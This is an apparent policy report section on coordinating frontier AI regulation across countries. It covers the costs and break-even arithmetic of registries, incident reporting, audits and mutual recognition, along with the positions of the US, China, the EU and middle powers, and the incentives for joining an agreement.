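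A common AI incident form would save frontier developers very little money. If ten developers each reported 20 incidents a year to four authorities, they would file 800 reports. Halving the €440 cost of each report would save them €176,000 a year in total. The case for a common form therefore depends on faster warnings.

Coordination also saves less where laws are already similar, as in California, New York and Illinois. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier developers to follow the strictest common standard everywhere. A single American standard would mainly spare them duplicate filings, unless it was weaker than the state laws. Illinois can already reduce duplication by accepting compliance with federal rules that are at least as strict, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

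Governments sometimes describe weaker rules as savings from simplification. The European Commission estimates that its proposed AI Act amendments would save up to €429.5 million a year, according to a European Parliament briefing. Just over half would come from ending companies' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI, and most of the rest from postponing the high-risk rules. The Commission did not carry out a separate impact assessment. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* criticises the savings estimates as simplistic and one-sided, because other effects could outweigh them. A fair comparison would subtract the value of the protection people lose.

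### How far anyone has measured the benefits

Estimates exist of what governments and companies save by avoiding duplicate procedures, as with the EU portal, but not of the other benefits of coordinating AI rules. No study has measured, for example, how much damage an earlier warning about an AI incident prevents. One could estimate this roughly by multiplying the days gained, the damage per day and the chance that someone acts on the warning. If a warning arrived ten days earlier, the harm cost $2 million a day and the chance of action was 50 percent, the benefit would be $10 million. Any of these three numbers could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

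There is better evidence for deterrence in other fields, notably from the Gujarat trial of pollution auditors. No comparable experiment has tested whether audits or registries make AI developers more careful.

Better evidence for later rules is the hardest benefit to price. McKernon and colleagues argue that a registry would help governments forecast AI progress, write better laws and train their own experts. These benefits are plausible, but nobody has measured them. Encode (2025), a co-sponsor of SB 53, wrote that the benefits of avoiding catastrophic harm greatly outweigh the bill's costs. That may be true, but it depends on how much the law reduces the chance of a catastrophe.

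Governments could improve the evidence cheaply by recording three measures before a new instrument starts: the hours developers spend on each filing, the number of repeated tests, and the time between an incident and the first warning abroad. Without these baselines, nobody can tell later whether coordination helped.

### When an instrument pays for itself

Suppose a set of joint safety measures costs $500 million a year and might prevent a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. The measures break even if they reduce the yearly probability of the disaster by

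$500 million ÷ $1 trillion = 0.0005, or 0.05 percentage points.

A trillion-dollar disaster is plausible. In 2020 the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated that COVID-19 would cost the United States alone $16 trillion, including the value of lost lives and health.

The result depends on the size of the disaster and on how much the measures reduce its probability, and nobody knows either number well. The required reduction rises to 0.5 percentage points if the disaster would cost $100 billion and falls to 0.005 points if it would cost $10 trillion.

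The reduction in turn depends on how likely the disaster was to begin with:

| Yearly probability without the measures | Share of the risk they must remove to break even |
|---|---|
| 1% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 50% |
| 0.04% | Impossible, since it exceeds 100% |

Someone who puts the yearly risk of disaster at 1 percent needs only modest confidence in the measures to support them, while someone who puts it at 0.04 percent should reject them even if they work perfectly. People cannot settle this dispute from experience in time. Cutting the yearly risk by 0.05 percentage points prevents one disaster every 2,000 years on average, so ten years without one would be almost no evidence either way.

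Lost innovation adds to the cost. If AI products bring users benefits worth $400 billion a year and the measures reduce these by 0.5 percent, users lose $2 billion a year. This raises the total cost to $2.5 billion and the required reduction in risk fivefold, to 0.25 percentage points. A small slowdown can therefore cost more than the whole public budget. Coordination can also lower the total cost. If mutual recognition saved developers and users $1 billion a year in duplicate tests and delays, the required reduction would fall to 0.15 percentage points.

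The calculation is most useful for comparing instruments. A registry that costs $20 million a year and delays no releases would break even if it reduced the yearly risk of the same disaster by 0.002 percentage points. A licensing system that delays every model needs much stronger evidence to justify it. But officials should not estimate each instrument's benefits separately and add them up, because some instruments prevent harm only in combination. For example, a registry prevents harm only if someone uses its entries to check a model or respond to an incident.

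### The instruments compared

The ratings below are judgments based on the figures above and on precedents in other industries. Costs include delay to developers. The last column rates how strong the evidence is that each instrument would deliver its main benefit for frontier AI.

| Instrument | Cost | Speed of setting up | Main benefit | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked registries | Low: a few million dollars a year for each large jurisdiction | One to two years | Officials know which models exist and whom to call | Moderate: registries work in other industries, but nobody has measured the effect on AI safety |
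| Checks and joint tests | Medium: tens of millions a year for a capable institute | Two to three years, mainly to recruit experts | Exposes false entries and dangerous abilities | Moderate: tests have found real weaknesses but cannot prove safety |
| Audits and certification | Medium to high: high if releases must wait | Three to five years | Lets others rely on a check | Mixed: good trial evidence for independent auditors, but notable failures elsewhere |
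| Mutual recognition | Low to run, slow to negotiate | Five to twenty years | Fewer repeated tests and delays | Moderate for savings, weak for safety |
| Jurisdictional certification | High: no published estimate | Ten years or more | Raises standards in states with weak oversight | Weak: older regimes changed laws more reliably than practice |
| Incident reporting on a common form | Low: a shared portal costs several million to build | One to two years | Earlier warning | Moderate for savings, weak for harm prevented |
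| Emergency channel and exercises | Low to prepare, high if a false alarm shuts down a model | Months for a basic channel | Faster containment | Weak: no large AI emergency has tested one |

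## Getting governments to join and comply

An agreement to coordinate AI rules needs the consent of whoever controls the information, models or markets it relies on. For frontier models, that usually means the United States and China. Other governments can still act alone in their own markets, courts and public purchasing.

### Whose consent each instrument needs

| Instrument | Whose consent it needs | What that party gains | What it gives up |
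|---|---|---|---|
| Linked registries | Governments that host frontier developers | Basic facts and contacts for foreign models | Some secrecy about its own industry |
| Joint tests | The developer, unless a law compels access, and its home government | Fewer repeated tests; more trust in a good result | Control over who sees a bad result |
| Domestic certification | The national legislature | Power over companies that sell there | Early access to some new models |
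| Mutual recognition | Both governments and their regulators | Cheaper exports | The final say over some imports |
| Jurisdictional certification | Enough large markets to make exclusion costly | Minimum standards abroad | Freedom to trade with violators |
| Cross-border incident notices | The authority that first receives a report | Warnings from other countries | Business, if others overreact to its warnings |
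| Emergency channel | The governments at each end | Less risk of mistaking an accident for an attack | Some information about its own failures |

Agreements also depend on consent within each government, and those that need the least are often the easiest to abandon. A US president can open an emergency channel alone, but the next president can close it. A formal treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, which is very hard to get.

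### What the main governments want

The Trump administration rejects international control of AI but will make limited agreements with China. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. *America's AI Action Plan*, published two months earlier, argued that many of these bodies promoted burdensome rules or were open to Chinese influence.

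Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took a more cooperative line towards China in his prepared remarks of 10 November 2026. He wanted the two countries to reduce shared risks and avoid misunderstandings, but said they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). When Trump agreed to the incident channel in September, he also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. He has argued that slowing AI development would help China catch up (Sedensky, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, 2026).

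The two American positions are compatible. Unlike an international inspectorate, the channel gives no outside body authority over American companies and lets the United States stop using it at any time.

China wants the UN to be the main forum. Its *Global AI Governance Action Plan* of July 2025 supports a UN scientific panel and a global dialogue, and China has also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) makes a more detailed case for the UN. It was written mostly by Chinese researchers for the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation, and is not a government document. It proposes a platform, mandated by the UN General Assembly, that would set standards and have some oversight powers. Conventions would gradually add binding duties. The paper also criticises export controls and rules made by "small cliques".

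A UN framework would suit China because every country has one vote in the General Assembly and many developing countries share its objections to export controls. But Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential weights and training processes. Chinese support for a UN body is therefore weak evidence that China would let the body inspect its developers. China is more likely to accept checks that leave the weights with its own regulator.

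The EU relies on access to its market to bind foreign companies. In its *International Digital Strategy* of June 2025, the Commission also promises to promote a rules-based digital order abroad. But enforcement against American developers could lead to retaliation. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026) quotes a warning that the US administration may treat such enforcement as an attack on American commercial interests, as it did with EU action under digital competition rules. Developers are also unsure what compliance requires. The law firm Slaughter and May found in September that many of the issues most important to them remained unclear.

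Countries without frontier developers have no common position. The British government promised AI legislation but has concentrated on attracting American investment, according to Wilkinson and colleagues. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said at Davos in January 2026 that Canada was working with other democracies to avoid having to choose between dominant powers and giant technology companies. Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile have drafted bills that would legally require developers to assess risks, evaluate models and report incidents. Schwab and colleagues found no other texts outside the EU that would impose all three requirements. None of the bills had passed by the end of July 2026.

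Most of these governments want access to the best models. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations early use of its Mythos model, and the first list included no firm or government outside the United States. According to Leicht's *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, the US government intervened when the company wanted to expand the list. A government that fears losing access has reason to avoid a quarrel with the country that controls it.

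### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created two bodies that deal only with non-military AI and cannot make binding rules. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who summarise the evidence each year without prescribing policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for governments and others.

In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, while China and America's European allies voted in favour. The Dialogue's first meeting was due in Geneva in July 2026 and its second in New York in 2027. *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, 2026) describes the Geneva meetings as a chance to begin building a global AI agency. The Dialogue's founding resolution provides only for a summary by its co-chairs,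 so governments would have to decide separately to create an agency.

The UN process has produced new institutions but no binding commitments on AI. The panel could still be useful without American support, because governments that cannot test frontier models themselves need evidence from a source that neither the developers nor their home governments control. It will be less useful if American companies withhold information.

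### Can countries without frontier developers influence them?

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Anton Leicht argues that "the heyday of governing the US from outside its borders is over." In Leicht's view, foreign rules work best when few politicians are paying attention, because officials can then settle technical details quietly and companies build the rules into their routines before opposition forms. Leicht argues that AI is now too prominent for this, and that if an EU requirement becomes a real burden, a developer can ask the US administration for help. Leicht expects a Democratic president to be little more welcoming of foreign rules.

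He also thinks the attempt does harm. Americans may come to see AI safety as a foreign project, while voters elsewhere may resent using their country's limited influence for a global cause. He wants these countries to prepare for AI that others build by strengthening their defences against misuse and protecting their economies. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, likewise think such countries can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

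Schwab and colleagues reply that governments can close many gaps at home before any treaty. Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions they studied have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on its findings. The others could give an existing regulator that power. Dubai's financial centre closed a similar gap in 2026, when it added a certification framework to check compliance with its 2023 ban on certain uses of AI.

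A country with weak powers can also rely on the EU's. It could keep a database of serious incidents, using the same categories as the EU's code, and share the entries with the AI Office, which can demand information or restrict a model. However, whether the AI Office acted would depend on its own priorities, and any restriction would apply only in the EU.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Schwab and colleagues acknowledge that most of the rules they found already govern deployment, as Leicht recommends. The changes they propose would give governments more control over what people sell and use in their own countries. This would influence a developer only if the market were worth more than the cost of meeting its conditions. Leicht's argument is strong against a small country that tries to slow American AI research, but much weaker against one that bars its hospitals from buying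 an untested model.

Acting together would let these countries offer a larger market. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) draws this lesson from earlier cyber crises. *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025) goes further, proposing that they pool computing power to build their own frontier models. It points out that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China.

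Money is a larger obstacle than talent. Five American companies expect to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it for AI, and no coalition of middle powers could match that, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency*. Leicht adds that governments may try to protect uncompetitive domestic models by shutting out better foreign ones, which would make the rest of their economies less competitive. A joint project could still give its members a developer they can regulate directly, even if its models were somewhat behind the frontier.

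### Do EU rules spread by themselves?

Scholars call the spread of EU rules beyond Europe the "Brussels effect". A rule can spread when companies follow it everywhere because separate versions of a product cost too much, or when other governments copy it into their own law. While the AI Act was still a draft, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) tentatively predicted that parts of it would spread in both ways.

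Few governments have copied the EU AI Act. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* names Peru as the main exception and reports that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, concludes that "experimentalist governance" describes the Act's influence abroad better than the Brussels effect does. In that theory, jurisdictions pursue broad goals in their own ways and learn from one another.

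The effect on companies is harder to judge. Christoph (2026), as summarised by Schwab and colleagues, argues that companies can keep one model and vary only the paperwork. Christoph contrasts this with the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law. To comply with it, companies rebuilt the systems that store and process personal data, and then had little reason to keep weaker systems for other countries.

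Iradukunda (2025) expects the safety measures in the EU's code of practice to spread because they apply to the model itself. Christoph partly agrees and accepts that safety rules for frontier models may eventually require changes to the model.

Whether a company applies an EU measure worldwide probably depends more on the measure's cost than on whether it counts as paperwork or safety. Suppose a separate European version of a model costs $50 million a year to maintain. Applying an EU safety measure worldwide is cheaper if it would lose the company $20 million in sales elsewhere, but the company will keep two versions if it would lose $200 million.

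Many safeguards do not require a second model. Filters on questions and answers, and checks on who may open an account, work outside the model's weights, so a company can vary them by country at little cost. Changes made in training are more likely to spread to other countries. The benefits of safety tests are also more likely to spread, because when a company fixes a flaw for Europe, it usually fixes it for everyone who uses the same model.

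The available data mostly measure attention to the EU AI Act, and a company can mention the law without changing its products. According to *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, a Thomson Reuters Foundation study of almost 3,000 companies found that nearly half of those citing the Act had their headquarters outside the EU. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) looks for references to the Act on the model-hosting site Hugging Face. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026) judged it too early to assess in detail how the new rules in the EU, South Korea and California affect companies' practices or actual harm.

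Three comparisons could settle much of the dispute:

- **The same model in different places.** Researchers could send identical dangerous requests from European and Brazilian accounts and compare how often the model refuses. They should repeat this over time, since the EU gained its enforcement powers only in August 2026.
- **Companies inside and outside the code.** Meta refused to sign it in 2025, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. The comparison would be imperfect, because companies that already met the standard had more reason to sign.
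- **Requirements that only the EU imposes.** A safety framework published worldwide proves little, since California requires one too. Stronger evidence would be a costly change to a model that no other jurisdiction demanded and that the company made everywhere.

Christoph's argument would look stronger if refusal rates differed by country while the models' weights stayed the same. If companies retrained their models to meet an EU rule and sold the safer version everywhere, Iradukunda would be right about the measures that matter most.

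### Waiting for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues think rapid progress on global rules may become possible only after an AI crisis. The United States and China now put national advantage first, international bodies cannot enforce decisions, and private companies hold most of the relevant information. A crisis would make inaction more damaging and make it harder for governments to block an agreement. The 2007–08 financial crisis, for example, led governments to create the Financial Stability Board and adopt stricter international rules for banks.

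Chatham House advises governments to prepare for emergencies now by drafting treaties, agreeing on limits that no AI system should cross, giving public AI institutes a formal role in the response and building ways to shut models down. Under this plan, negotiators could leave disputes over enforcement, cost and sovereignty until a treaty was ready to take effect. This would make drafting easier, but governments would then face their hardest disagreements in the middle of an emergency.

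The paper's historical evidence is weaker than it looks because its three main cases are all crises, so they cannot show how often governments reach agreement without one. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a counterexample to the idea that agreement requires a crisis. Governments agreed to limit the chemicals that damage the ozone layer before the worst health effects appeared, although the discovery of the ozone hole two years earlier had added urgency. A crisis can also divide governments, and Wilkinson and colleagues themselves call the disjointed response to COVID-19 a cautionary tale.

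The AI incidents of July 2026 crossed borders and led to a US investigation, but they caused little lasting damage, so they don't show how governments would respond to a disaster. Two months later, the US and China agreed on an incident channel, which shows that a modest step is possible without a disaster.

Chesterman and Hall argue for creating an international agency now because they do not want a few companies or powerful states to determine the future of AI. American opposition makes such an agency unlikely soon. The case for preparing is still stronger than the case for waiting, because registries, contact lists and tested shutdown procedures would help in a crisis whether or not a treaty followed.

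### Where to start

| Starting point | Who must agree at first | What it could do soonest | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small club | A few governments with large markets | Common incident forms, linked registries and joint tests | Outsiders may see it as a bloc, and it may lack the leading developers |
| US–China deal | Two governments | Emergency alerts; perhaps shared testing methods | Depends on two leaders, and nobody else has a say |
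| Universal body | Most of the world's governments | Shared evidence and a voice for every country | Slow, and the United States objects |
| ICT4Peace's division | The leading AI powers for the binding part; any willing states for the rest | Voluntary technical standards | The binding part still needs the United States and China |

In a paper for the Geneva-based ICT4Peace Foundation, Stauffacher proposes the division in the last row and models it on banking regulation. After 2008, governments set common standards for banks whose failure could endanger the world economy and left most other banking rules to each country. Similarly, the binding AI rules would cover only models that were trained with roughly 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP and had also shown capabilities well beyond earlier systems.

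This is the most useful way to divide the work, because negotiations over weapons and loss of control would not have to wait for agreement on hiring tools. But the comparison with banking is limited, because the United States helped write the banking standards after a crisis that started there, and it has shown no similar interest in writing binding rules for AI.

The strongest objection to a club is that it would exclude most of the world again. In 2024 the UN's advisory body on AI looked at seven major initiatives outside the UN. The G7 countries took part in all of them, while 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, took part in none (Stauffacher also cites this figure). For example, eleven countries from outside the Council of Europe helped negotiate its AI treaty, but none was from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia, according to Schwab and colleagues. Cameroon and Ghana became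 observers only after the text was final.

The figure of 118 countries is a good argument about fairness but a poor measure of who can make an agreement work. Few, if any, of those countries could switch off a frontier model, so their absence need not prevent an emergency agreement between the United States and China. Their absence matters more for trade and access, where they could be shut out of markets or models by rules they never voted on. The figure also doesn't count the UN's own bodies, in which all of them can take part.

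Stauffacher thinks most countries will reject binding limits unless they also get access to AI, through shared computing centres, open models and help adapting those models to local needs. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty promised peaceful nuclear technology to states that renounced nuclear weapons, and many developing countries think the nuclear powers did not deliver enough. To avoid the same complaint, an AI agreement should fund access from the start.

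The Montreal Protocol combined pressure with help. Members restricted trade in the controlled chemicals with non-members, and in 1990 they created a fund to pay developing countries' costs. China joined in 1991, India in 1992, and eventually every UN member. AI is a harder case because companies are not developing substitutes for downloadable frontier models, as they were for the chemicals, and customs officers cannot stop a download as they could a shipment.

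A club does not need identical rules. Bennett School (2026), a policy institute at Cambridge, describes how countries can coordinate when different methods achieve the same result. It argues that the Southeast Asian group ASEAN has more influence than its technology would suggest because it hosts discussions that bring together American, Chinese and Indian initiatives. A club could start with incident forms and joint tests, publish its entry conditions and admit any country that meets them. The US–China channel could develop separately.

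### When joining pays

A government deciding whether to join can start with a simple sum. Suppose a state sells $10 billion of AI products abroad each year, and joining would cost it $3 billion a year. Non-members lose access to members' markets. If members buy a share *s* of the state's exports, joining pays when

10 × *s* > 3, so *s* > 30%.

The order in which countries join therefore matters. If the EU buys 25 percent of the state's exports and Japan buys 8 percent, the state should stay out while the EU is the only member and join once Japan does. Some countries have to join before this calculation would justify it, so a club needs a few founders with large markets or strong reasons of their own.

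The threshold moves a long way when other costs and benefits enter the sum. Each row below changes one thing.

| Change | Joining pays if members buy more than |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| Members give the state computing power and model access worth $1 billion a year | 20% |
| A powerful non-member retaliates with tariffs that cost the state $4 billion a year | 70% |
| The state counts lost profit instead of lost sales, and earns $4 billion on its $10 billion of exports | 75% |

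The last row makes the most important correction. A company that loses a sale also avoids the cost of fulfilling it and may find another buyer, so export figures overstate the threat of exclusion.

Security can make joining more or less attractive. Suppose the agreement would reduce the state's expected losses from AI disasters by $2 billion a year. A small state would get most of that protection even if it stayed out, so it would have little added reason to join. If the agreement would fail without the state, as it might without the United States or China, the full $2 billion counts as a benefit of joining, and the threshold falls to 10 percent.

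Rivalry is harder to account for, because a government may care more about staying ahead than about its total gains. If it believes that safety rules would slow its own developers more than its rival's, it may refuse to join even when members buy all its exports. Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that many supporters of global rules mistake the problem for one of coordination. Assurances that others will comply help only with governments that would accept the limits if everyone else did. A government that wants to win the race needs a different reason to join, such as fear of an accident that neither side could control.

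The sum also assumes that members obey the rules. Suppose members buy 60 percent of the state's exports, and it could pretend to comply for $500 million instead of paying the full $3 billion. Cheating would save $2.5 billion a year but put $6 billion of sales at risk. If *d* is the chance that members discover the cheating and exclude the state, honest compliance is cheaper when

6 × *d* > 2.5, so *d* > 42%.

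Few AI agreements could promise that today. In the 24 countries that Qiao and colleagues assessed, fewer than 30 percent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Random retests and whistleblower protections would make violations more likely to be discovered. Members should also agree in advance on smaller penalties, such as suspending recognition of the offending state's test results, because a threat to end $6 billion of trade over a first offence would be hard to believe.
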